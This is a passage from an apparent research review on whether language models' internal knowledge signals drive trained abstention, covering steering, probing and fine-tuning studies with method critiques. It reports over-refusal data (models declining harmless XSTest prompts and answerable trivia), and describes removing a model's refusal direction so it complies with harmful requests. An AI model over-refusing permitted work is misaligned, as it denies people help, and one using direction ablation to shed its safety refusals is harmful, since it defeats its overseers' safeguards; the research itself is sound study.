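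This test involves no intervention, so it avoids the problem of unnatural values. It also measures confidence before abstention is an option, so the later choice cannot have influenced the measurement. But it shows only a correlation, and something else could affect both confidence and abstention.

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in the second phase and calculated for each the margin

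m = (highest probability of a real option) − (probability of abstaining).

The steering vector was the difference between the average residual-stream vectors of 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual-stream vector and multiplied it by at most 2, so the largest push was 6% of that length. This is far smaller than the push Ferrando and colleagues used, but again the researchers did not check it against the natural range.

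Without steering, the abstention rate was 28.2%. Across layers 30 to 40, it ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, attributed 67.1% of the change to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options and 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

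This result is less conclusive than it appears from the figures, because the probability of abstaining is part of the margin used to build the vector. The model gave abstaining an average probability of 27% on the low-margin questions and 12% on the high-margin ones, so the vector could encode a readiness to abstain as well as confidence. The mediation analysis has a similar problem. It measures the shift in confidence by the probabilities of the five options, and the model abstains when the fifth is the most probable, so the supposed cause is almost the same quantity as the effect. A vector built from the first phase, before abstaining was an option, would have been a cleaner test. Kumaran and colleagues chose the second phase because they wanted the confidence signal as it operates while the model decides whether to abstain.

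In the fourth phase, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence continued to predict its choices. The models can evidently combine the stated threshold with some estimate of confidence, but they don't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%.

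A model's confidence can also affect whether it answers without reliably predicting whether the answer is right. When steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. It therefore got about half of the additional questions right, so at the low-confidence setting it had been declining many questions it could answer. A probe on activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, although the same activations explained 58% of the variance in the model's confidence. Abstention training that teaches a model to decline based on this signal would lead it to decline some questions it could answer and answer others incorrectly.

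The multiple-choice format limits how far the results apply to open questions. The prompt in the second phase warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A model that abstained may therefore have judged that the right answer was missing, rather than that it didn't know the answer. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, found almost no information about its later confidence. The signal in these experiments seems to arise when the model compares the options, which an open question such as "When was Wilson Brown born?" doesn't provide.

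## Comparing models before and after training

Experiments on a single trained model can show that a knowledge signal influences whether the model declines to answer, but not that training gave the signal this influence. Researchers can test this by running the same questions through a model before and after training and looking for changes inside it. Such studies mostly find that the model's existing representations of knowledge survive fine-tuning, while the mechanism for declining to answer changes more. However, the study that comes closest to testing the reuse hypothesis started from chat models that already abstained.

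### Separating the detector from the link

In the formal model, the chance of declining is sigmoid(a·s + b), where the signal is s = w·h. Training could change the detector w, the link a between the signal and declining, or the general tendency to decline b, and each needs to be measured separately.

To check the detector, researchers can fit a probe to the original model's vectors and apply it unchanged to the tuned model's vectors. If the probe still works, the tuned model represents the difference between known and unknown along the same direction as the original. Fitting a new probe to the tuned model is a weaker test, because it succeeds if the information lies along any direction.

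To check the link, researchers can raise the signal by the same amount in both models and compare the effect on declining. Each unit of s multiplies the odds of declining by e^a. If training raises a from 0.5 to 2, one extra unit multiplies the odds by 1.6 before training and by 7.4 afterwards. A change in b alone would not affect these multipliers. As in any steering experiment, the increase should keep the signal within its natural range.

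Patching a vector from one model into the same place in the other tests the representation and the later layers that use it together. If the tuned model behaves normally with a vector from the original, its later layers can still use the old representation. This test only makes sense if directions keep roughly the same meaning in both models. They often do, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. For example, the directions for Gemma's entity latents carried over from a base model to its chat version.

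### Old abilities in a new wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small transformers with precisely defined abilities. They compiled some models directly from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count a different letter.

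Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's old ability and usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of it. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old behavior, as did a few steps of further training on the original task. A linear probe could still recover the original answer from the tuned model.

The reuse hypothesis proposes something close to a wrapper for abstention, in which the old signal of ignorance would stay in place and training would add a small step that turns it into "I don't know". But the counting experiments also show that a model can wrap the wrong ability. In some of the training data, the new letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one. If the difference is three, the model can get every training example right by counting the old letter and adding three, but it will fail on strings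 where the difference isn't three. Jain and colleagues call an ability "weakly relevant" if it works only on the training examples, and "strongly relevant" if it gives the right answer across the whole task.

The spelling detector described earlier could arise in the same way. A pre-trained model can presumably already detect unusual spellings, so training would only have to link them to "I don't know". Comparing the two models would show every old representation intact, but the reuse hypothesis would still be false because spelling isn't a signal of knowledge. Evidence that training preserved the old representations therefore counts against a newly built detector, but it doesn't show which old signal the training used.

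*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models fine-tuned on mathematics. These models improve at entity tracking, or following entities through a text. Mostly the same circuit does this before and after fine-tuning, by tracking the correct entity's position, and the tuned models do better mainly because they handle this positional information better. Training therefore strengthened an existing mechanism. But entity tracking concerns what the text says about an entity, not whether the model learned anything about it in pre-training, so the result is only an analogy for abstention.

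### What post-training preserves

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with two post-trained versions of each, an intermediate one with supervised fine-tuning only and the final chat model. The comparisons mainly use Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Du and colleagues first asked where the models store facts. They gave each model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it answer TRUE or FALSE. Then they copied vectors one at a time from the true statement into the false one and mapped which copies moved the answer towards TRUE. In Llama, the maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. This shows that the most important locations stayed the same, but smaller changes could have gone unnoticed because the maps set everything in the lower half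 of the range to zero.

Vectors from the base model almost always worked when patched into the post-trained model, but vectors patched in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of knowledge still work after post-training and that new ones develop alongside them. The survival of the old representations fits the reuse hypothesis well, but a probe fitted to the base model could miss new representations that also affect abstention.

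The direction that separates true statements from false ones was similar in all three versions of Llama. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model classified the chat model's vectors with 95.9% accuracy, slightly better than the chat model's own probe (94.7%). Across six test sets, the two probes' accuracies differed by at most 3.8 percentage points. Steering with the base model's direction also changed the chat model's TRUE and FALSE answers about as well as steering with the chat model's own direction.

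However, a signal of truth is different from a signal of ignorance. The model has to know something about Seattle to judge that it isn't in France, so both the true and false statements in these datasets are about things the model probably knows. A statement about an invented town might fall anywhere on the truth axis.

The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues computed it from harmful requests and ordinary instructions, so it relates to safety refusals, not to missing knowledge. They took the direction from each version of Llama and tested it in the final chat model. If a direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

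| Direction used in the chat model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |
| From the fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| From the chat model itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction has almost no effect in the chat model. In the intermediate version, it works in one of the two tests, where adding it raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%.

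The two directions could differ even if training didn't change how the model detects harm. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless requests must mostly reflect their content. The chat model refused nearly all the harmful requests, so its difference also reflects the decision to refuse.

After abstention training, the average difference between the vectors for unknown and known questions includes the decision to decline as well as the signal of ignorance. The cosine between this difference and the old direction would then fall even if the model reused the old signal perfectly. Applying the old probe to the new vectors is a better test, since it measures whether the old direction still separates unknown questions from known ones.

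Du and colleagues also tried to explain why chat models and base models differ in their confidence in their outputs. They looked at "entropy neurons", which adjust how spread out the model's output probabilities are without changing which word ranks first. Largely the same neurons did this before and after post-training, so they can't explain the difference. Whether post-training changes the answer-confidence signal therefore remains open.

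### The most direct test

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared chat models before and after training that included abstention fine-tuning. They built 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and a matched control for each. They had a language model write the controls and gave it an example that asks for four phone numbers.

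| Reason to decline | Prompt to decline | Control to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The number of Zane Carter, a character in the novel *The Lost City* | The number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | The number of a named person in the user's apartment building | The number of the building's management office |

The prompts cover 20 subjects, from personal data and official documents to medical and legal guidance. Son and colleagues started with 600 pairs of prompts that a model should decline and filtered them with fixed rules and a second language model. They then wrote and checked the controls, which left 269 complete sets.

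Son and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained each model first with CRaFT, a method of abstention fine-tuning, and then with FalseReject, a method that teaches safety refusal while trying to avoid refusals of harmless requests. To compare the three original models with the three trained ones, they kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined both prompts they should decline and answered both controls. This last step reduced the number of sets from 269 to 213.

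For each model, they took the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt and fitted a linear probe to separate the knowledge prompts from their controls. In the table, "alignment" is the cosine between the abstention direction and the safety direction. Each direction is the average difference between the declined prompts and their controls. The last two columns give the accuracy of a probe fitted to one kind of refusal and tested on the other.

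| Model | Abstention probe accuracy | Alignment | Safety probe tested on abstention | Abstention probe tested on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.947 | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.960 | 0.745 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.962 | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.962 | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 0.962 | 0.711 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
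| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.956 | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

The abstention probes are about as accurate after tuning as before. The largest change, 1.3 percentage points in Llama, amounts to about six of the 426 prompts. The alignment falls slightly in all three models. The safety probe transfers much better than the abstention probe both before and after tuning, and Son and colleagues infer that this asymmetry was already present in the original models rather than created by tuning.

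On ordinary questions from TriviaQA, training made all three models decline more often, and most of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% |
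| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 67.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |

Qwen's additional refusals were highly selective. If they had fallen at random on the questions Qwen used to answer, its share of correct answers would have dropped from 45.3% to about 34%, but it hardly changed. A stronger link to a knowledge signal would produce this result. A lower threshold for declining could also produce it, provided the original model already tended to decline the questions it was least likely to get right. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the declined questions each model could have answered, which the table doesn't show.

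### Stability by selection

Son and colleagues found that behavior changed after training while the internal signal stayed the same, but they measured the two on different prompts. The behavior changed on TriviaQA, while they applied the probes only to prompts on which every model behaved identically before and after training. The results are therefore weaker evidence for reuse than they first appear.

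The formal model shows that this selection can hide a large change in the link. Suppose the signal is +2 for unknown cases and −2 for known ones, with b = 0. If training doubles the link from a = 2 to a = 4, the model's rate of declining rises from 98.2% to 99.97% on unknown cases and falls from 1.8% to 0.03% on known ones. Nearly every prompt would pass the filter, and the two models would look alike on those prompts. At least one model behaved differently on the 56 sets that failed the filter, so those sets may have been the best place to look for an effect of training.

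The selection also makes it unclear what the probes detect. Every model declined every knowledge prompt and answered every control, so a probe that detects only the coming decision to decline would score as well as one that detects the model's knowledge. A probe could also separate many of these pairs by whether the prompt names a famous institution, because the knowledge prompts ask about fictional, nonexistent or unverifiable things and the instructions for the controls favored widely known institutions. Son and colleagues compared some of their probes with ones fitted to shuffled labels, which guards against chance results but not against cues in the wording.

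Their probes are also a weak test of whether the detector stayed the same, because they fitted a new one to each model. The information that separates the prompts was available before and after training, but it could have moved to a different direction. Applying a probe from one model to the vectors of the other, as Du and colleagues did, would have ruled this out.

Son and colleagues added the directions to the residual stream of the tuned models and found that the models declined more of the control prompts. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. They did not run these experiments on the original models, so we don't know whether adding the directions had a larger effect after training.

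Even that experiment could not show a link forming for the first time, because chat training had already taught all three original models to abstain to some extent. They declined between 12% and 25% of TriviaQA questions before Son and colleagues trained them. The comparison also combines the effects of abstention training and safety training. CRaFT alone raised Llama's refusals on TriviaQA to 39.7%, and the safety training that followed lowered them to 30.5%.

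The results still give the reuse hypothesis limited support. They are evidence that, at least in these models, abstention fine-tuning does not erase or scramble the information that separates answerable prompts from unanswerable ones. They also show that this information was easy to read before the additional training, so CRaFT did not need to create it, but they do not show whether CRaFT used it.

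### Do different reasons for declining share a direction?

If the model has one general mechanism for declining, abstention training could connect a knowledge signal to it without building a new one. But training could also make the mechanism easier to trigger, which would increase refusals of every kind.

Son and colleagues argue that abstention and safety refusals start from a shared mechanism and diverge later. The abstention and safety directions are most similar about a quarter to halfway through the network, while the parts specific to each kind of refusal emerge mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule.

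Translating the final-layer directions into scores for words provides further evidence. The shared direction gives higher scores to words such as "sorry" and "regret" than to "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" on the knowledge side from "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. In steering experiments on the tuned models, adding the part specific to one kind of refusal also changed the reason the model gave for declining.

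Some of this evidence adds less than it seems to. Son and colleagues report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. But this number follows from the cosine alone. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the projection is

√((1 + c)/2),

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.699 and 0.95 for c = 0.794. Even two completely unrelated directions, with c = 0, would have a projection of 0.71.

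The matched prompts may also inflate the cosine between the two directions. In the phone number example, both prompts the model declines are about an individual, and both controls are about an institution. Subtracting the controls therefore leaves a difference between people and institutions in both directions, regardless of why the model declines. The filter adds another shared component, because the model refuses every prompt on one side and answers every prompt on the other.

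The order of the two stages is also doubtful. To refuse because Zane Carter is fictional or the neighbor's number is private, the model must first represent that reason in some form. The divergence in the last layers may reflect the wording of the reason rather than the reason itself. Part of it could also be an effect of scale, because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer and the researchers did not rescale the differences they projected.

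The safety probe's better transfer may also have a simpler explanation. A probe fitted to the knowledge prompts may detect invented names, which neither the safety prompts nor their controls contain. It would then classify nearly all of these prompts as answerable and score about 50%, not far below the observed 58% to 63%. Since Son and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, a badly placed threshold could also explain part of the gap, as it did for the answerability directions of Lavi and colleagues.

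Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. At the layers where steering worked best, the direction for missing knowledge had a cosine of 0.19 with the safety direction and 0.16 with the direction for ambiguous questions. The cosine between the safety and ambiguity directions was 0.09. Random directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but larger than chance.

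Steering also had uneven effects. Steering along the direction for missing knowledge or for safety changed all three kinds of abstention, while the direction for ambiguity changed abstention for missing knowledge but not safety refusal. In one example, the model at first responded that it could not recall a film character called Susie Trenton. When the researchers subtracted the safety direction at a strength of 16, it named an invented actress in the role.

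A cosine of 0.19 might be enough to explain such a case, because subtracting 16 units of the safety direction also moves the residual stream 16 × 0.19, or about 3 units, against the direction for missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects even at low strengths. But two directions with no overlap could have the same effect if later layers use both to determine whether the model declines. Effects of one direction on another kind of abstention are therefore poor evidence of a shared direction, although they do suggest that the network combines signals for different reasons to abstain.

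Other evidence suggests that safety refusal and abstention have separate directions. In *Two Refusals or One?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop, Aaliyan found that the two directions were almost unrelated in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the safety direction greatly reduced safety refusal but not abstention, so abstention in that model seems to depend little on the safety direction. This need not contradict the example of Susie Trenton, because subtracting a fixed amount of a direction, unlike removing it, can push the model well past its natural range.

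The three studies used different models, prompts and layers, so their cosines are hard to compare. Son and colleagues may have found the most overlap because they selected prompts by the model's behavior. When every prompt in one group leads to a refusal, the average difference between the groups includes the entire decision to refuse. If the model declines only some of the prompts about unknown things, that decision makes up less of the difference, and a larger share is specific to the reason for refusing.

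Training a model on one kind of refusal and measuring the other avoids the problem of comparing directions. Son and colleagues did this while choosing their training method, when they also trained versions of each model for abstention only and for safety only. The table shows how often each version declined TriviaQA questions and harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution about safety.

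| Model and test | Original | Abstention training only | Safety training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 17.2% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmless prompts | 26.4% | 59.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trivia | 24.5% | 45.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless prompts | 35.3% | 54.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trivia | 12.2% | 37.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmless prompts | 82.8% | 68.6% | 79.6% |

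Safety training made all three models decline far more trivia questions, although it targeted unsafe requests. In Gemma, this lowered the share of correct answers from 68.2% to 45.5%. Abstention training made Llama and Qwen decline many more harmless prompts, as one would expect if it made them more likely to decline in general.

Gemma is an exception, since abstention training made it decline fewer of the harmless prompts. Safety training made Llama and Qwen decline fewer harmless prompts but more trivia questions, which a single threshold can't explain. FalseReject is meant to prevent needless refusals of harmless requests, so it may have taught the models to answer those prompts in particular. Even so, some of the additional abstention probably comes from a change in the tendency to decline rather than a stronger link from a knowledge signal.

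### Looking for new features

Comparing whole vectors can make training look less disruptive than it was. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on logical reasoning, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. The cosine between a model's vectors before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or higher in every case. But when Chopra ran the same vectors through an SAE trained on the original model, the cosine between the two sets of latents fell as low as 0.56. For refusal training, the cosine was 0.98 for the vectors and 0.71 for the latents in the last layer examined.

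When the cosine between an original vector and a new one is 0.96, the part of the new vector at right angles to the original has 28% of the new vector's length. Brzezinka eliminated Gemma 4's refusals about athletes by adding a vector only 13% as long as the residual-stream vector. If that addition were at right angles to the residual-stream vector, the cosine between the vectors before and after it would still be about 0.99. Whether a model abstains can therefore change completely even when its vectors stay highly similar.

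The latents may exaggerate the change between the original and tuned models. A slight shift can switch a latent on or off, and a dictionary learned from the original model may describe the tuned one less accurately. None of the four tasks trained the model to abstain when it lacked knowledge, so Chopra's result is relevant to how models are compared, but not to abstention.

Researchers can use a crosscoder to look for features that exist in only one of two models. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of latents for both models, with a separate direction for each latent in each model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this method to layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the same model in which Ferrando and colleagues found the entity latents.

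Earlier work had identified new features by comparing the lengths of a latent's two directions:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

Δ is 1 if the latent has no direction in the base model, and ½ if its directions in the two models are equally long. Latents with Δ above 0.9 count as "chat-only", but chat training did not necessarily create the concepts they represent.

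Minder and colleagues show that most of these latents were artifacts in the standard crosscoder, which can make a concept the base model already had look new in two ways. Its training penalizes the lengths of a latent's directions in both models, so if a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also represent a concept with one latent in the chat model and a combination of other latents in the base model.

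To detect such cases, they calculated how much each supposedly new latent's chat direction had to be scaled to fit the base model's vectors, then divided that by the scaling needed to fit the chat model's own vectors. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Many of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the standard crosscoder failed this test. A crosscoder trained to keep only the most active latents, without the penalty on length, largely avoided the problem.

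This correction matters because the artifacts bias the comparison against the reuse hypothesis. If the base model has a weak signal of ignorance that chat training strengthens, the standard crosscoder could make the strengthened signal look like a new detector.

Some latents remained specific to the chat model after the correction. Minder and colleagues describe latents for false information, for missing information and the limits of the model's knowledge, and for personal questions, along with several that respond to different refusal triggers. They also found that chat-specific latents help explain the difference between the two models' predictions, so they are not just a by-product of the method.

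A chat-specific latent for the boundaries of knowledge could be the new detector that rival accounts predict, or it could be part of the link. In the second case, the base model already has a signal for unfamiliar names, and chat training adds a feature that becomes active when this signal occurs in a user's question. The feature would be new and would respond to missing knowledge, but all of its information about knowledge would come from the old signal. One could test this by suppressing the old entity signals and checking whether the new latent still separates known from unknown names. If it does, chat training has either built a separate detector or connected the latent to another signal that the entity latents don't capture.

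## Training experiments that strengthen or weaken the link

Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. Experiments that vary the training data give better evidence of the cause. If the reuse hypothesis is right, labels that agree with the existing knowledge signal should be easier to learn and transfer better than labels that contradict it. Training that disturbs the signal, or that rewards answering when the signal indicates ignorance, should make abstention worse. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 support parts of these predictions, although most measured only what the trained models wrote.

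### How labels affect the link

In the formal model, the chance of declining is sigmoid(a·s + b). Let y be 1 if a training example shows the model declining and 0 if it shows an answer. One small step of training then changes the link a in proportion to

(y − P(decline)) · s.

If the model declines half of all questions before training, an unknown question (s = +2) labeled "decline" contributes (1 − 0.5) × 2 = +1, and a known question (s = −2) labeled "answer" contributes (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = +1. Both strengthen the link. Reversing either label changes that question's contribution to −1.

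When every label agrees with the signal, a keeps growing as long as training continues. If 20% of the labels contradict the signal, the model does best by declining 80% of the questions with s = +2. With b = 0, that means sigmoid(2a) = 0.8, so a settles at about 0.69. Removing the contradictory labels would make abstention much sharper.

However, this calculation would also hold if the model learned s during abstention training, because clean labels would strengthen the link between a new detector and abstention in the same way. Better abstention after cleaning the labels is therefore consistent with reuse, but only weak evidence for it over other explanations. A better test would compare two equally clean sets of labels, only one of which tracks the signal the model had before abstention training.

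### Answers attached to unfamiliar questions

An early experiment of this kind concerned hallucination more than abstention. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that when fine-tuning examples involve concepts the base model doesn't know, the model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses in those examples. The paper's first version, from 2024, describes the model's output as drifting towards a default response as questions become less familiar. This default is a confident guess if the unfamiliar training examples have confident answers, or "I don't know" if they have that response instead.

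For this to work, the unfamiliar questions in training and testing must share something the model can detect. Unfamiliarity itself is an obvious candidate. If the model already represents it, training would only need to teach the model which response to give. Hallucination and trained abstention would then depend on the same signal, linked to different outputs. But unfamiliar questions may also share rare words or an unusual style, so the finding doesn't establish what the model detects.

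Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of training facts that were new to the model. Models learned new facts much more slowly than facts they already knew, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new ones. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it holds the relevant fact. A model that ignores the name can hardly use an entity-recognition signal to decide whether to abstain.

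In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of this experiment. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 4B on English conversations from Open Assistant, a crowd-written dataset. To find out what the base model knew, they split each response into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim and sampled two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and no more than two produced an answer contradicting it.

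They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts. Each training set had 1,777 examples that gave an answer and 302 that declined. The sets were meant to differ only in the share of the answers' factual claims that were known. For the test, each model wrote biographies of 500 people and described 500 varied entities from the WildHalu benchmark.

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies declined | WildHalu entities declined | Biography claims supported by evidence |
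|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 39.1% |

The same number of abstention examples thus led one model to decline 214 biographies and another to decline 4. A detector based on the wording of the prompts could not easily explain this difference, because the prompts and the choice between answering and declining were the same for both models. The models differed in whether training made them assert things they didn't know while writing an answer. If a general signal of ignorance is also active during writing, training a model to make such assertions links that signal to continuing the answer, which works against the 302 examples that link it to declining.

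Training on unknown claims may instead have damaged the signal, or made the model more likely to answer in general. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last. Becker and colleagues tested only one base model on one dataset. They estimated the model's knowledge from sampled answers and did not examine its internal vectors.

Their full method removes unknown claims from the responses and replaces a response with a refusal if too little remains. It made the model decline more often but did not consistently make it more selective. On questions with invented nouns in the UnknownBench benchmark, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after conventional fine-tuning. But its published precision implies that it also declined 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. The odds of declining were 4.2 times as high for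 unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, up from 3.2. On questions with false premises, this ratio fell from 10 to 6.1. Most of the change on this benchmark therefore seems to come from a lower threshold for declining.

### Training on a probe's labels

An and colleagues look inside the model to find its contradictory labels. They call their method GeoDe and apply it to the chat version of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3 8B.

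1. The original model answers 10,000 questions from TriviaQA's training set. A linear probe learns to predict from the final-layer vector at the last token of a question whether the answer will be correct.

2. The probe scores the other 77,622 training questions by their distance from its boundary,

d(x) = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖.

A positive distance means that the probe predicts a correct answer, and a larger distance in either direction means a more confident prediction.

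3. GeoDe discards the three quarters of these questions that lie nearest the boundary, in what An and colleagues call the gray zone. About 19,400 questions remain.

4. Questions on the positive side keep their reference answer, and those on the negative side get "I don't know". The model is then ready for ordinary fine-tuning on these examples.

A variant reads the vector after the model has written its answer. The version described here is more relevant because it uses only information available before the answer.

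To score the result, An and colleagues count a question as known if the original model answered it correctly. They combine two scores:

F(answer) = 2 × known questions answered correctly / (known questions + questions answered)

F(abstain) = 2 × unknown questions declined / (unknown questions + questions declined)

The reliability score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two, out of 100. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the other three datasets test transfer. "Probe labels" refers to Probe-Tuning, an existing method that takes its labels from a probe but keeps the gray zone.

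| Model and test | Correctness labels (R-Tuning) | Probe labels | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
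| Qwen3 8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe beats correctness labels in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.3 points. But most of the gain comes from discarding questions, since probe labels alone beat correctness labels in only four comparisons and lose in three. If agreement with the internal signal were enough to make abstention easier to learn, probe labels should have had a clearer advantage.

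One reason for caution in interpreting this is that when the probe wrongly predicts that the model knows an answer, Probe-Tuning trains the model to state a fact it lacks. The experiments on unfamiliar examples suggest that this will encourage guessing, which could cancel out a benefit from agreement with the signal. Discarding the gray zone removes many of the probe's wrong predictions.

A filter that doesn't use the model's internal vectors also works fairly well. An and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions that Qwen got right every time or wrong every time. Training on these questions gave reliability scores of 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions. The gain over ordinary correctness labels was a little under half of GeoDe's. The GeoDe variant that uses the vector after the answer did no better, at 75.6 and 60.0. Cleaner labels therefore explain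 a good part of the improvement. But the consistency of sampled answers also reflects how certain the model is, so this filter may select for the same signal without measuring it.

Qwen scored higher when it was trained on questions farther from the probe's boundary. When An and colleagues trained it on the farthest quarter, a middle quarter and the nearest quarter of the questions, its scores on TriviaQA were 77.6, 74.6 and 73.2. In the tenth of the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so its labels there predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. Training on the nearest quarter still raised the score well above the 63.2 that Qwen reached when it was only prompted to decline if unsure. This may be because training on these labels still taught the model to use the probe's direction, which separates known from unknown questions much better farther from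 the boundary.

Training on only the clearest cases can lower the score. With the farthest 6.25% of questions, Qwen's TriviaQA score fell to 68.1, which An and colleagues attribute to too little data. Very clear cases also give the model little information about where to place its threshold for declining. In a separate experiment with 20,000 training examples, raising the share of examples with answers increased both correct and wrong answers, as a higher threshold would.

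The published scores also allow a rough estimate of whether GeoDe made the models more selective. The TriviaQA estimate assumes that the trained models never gave a wrong answer to a question the original model got right.

| Model and training | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correctness labels | 34% | 92% | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 29% | 90% | 23 |
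| Qwen3 8B, correctness labels | 29% | 79% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 28% | 85% | 14 |

On these figures, GeoDe made Qwen more selective but only made Llama more likely to answer. The Llama result is sensitive to the assumption, however. If both Llama models answered 5% of the known questions wrongly, the ratios would be 13 and 17, a modest improvement in selectivity.

GeoDe can also inherit errors from the probe. One of An and colleagues' tests adds relevant passages to the prompt. When Qwen was asked where Latin originated, the probe confidence was 0.605. It fell to 0.456 after a passage containing the correct answer, "Italic languages", was added, then rose to 0.721 after a further passage without the answer. Qwen then gave the wrong answer, "River Tiber". In the version of this test where every passage contained the answer, GeoDe's reliability score was 61.8, slightly below the 63.7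 for correctness labels.

An and colleagues fitted their probe to the original models and evaluated the trained models by their answers. They did not check whether the original probe still worked after training, or whether raising its signal had a larger effect than before on whether the models declined to answer. GeoDe shows that an internal signal is useful for choosing training data, but not that the trained model depends on that signal.

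### Labels from the model's own uncertainty

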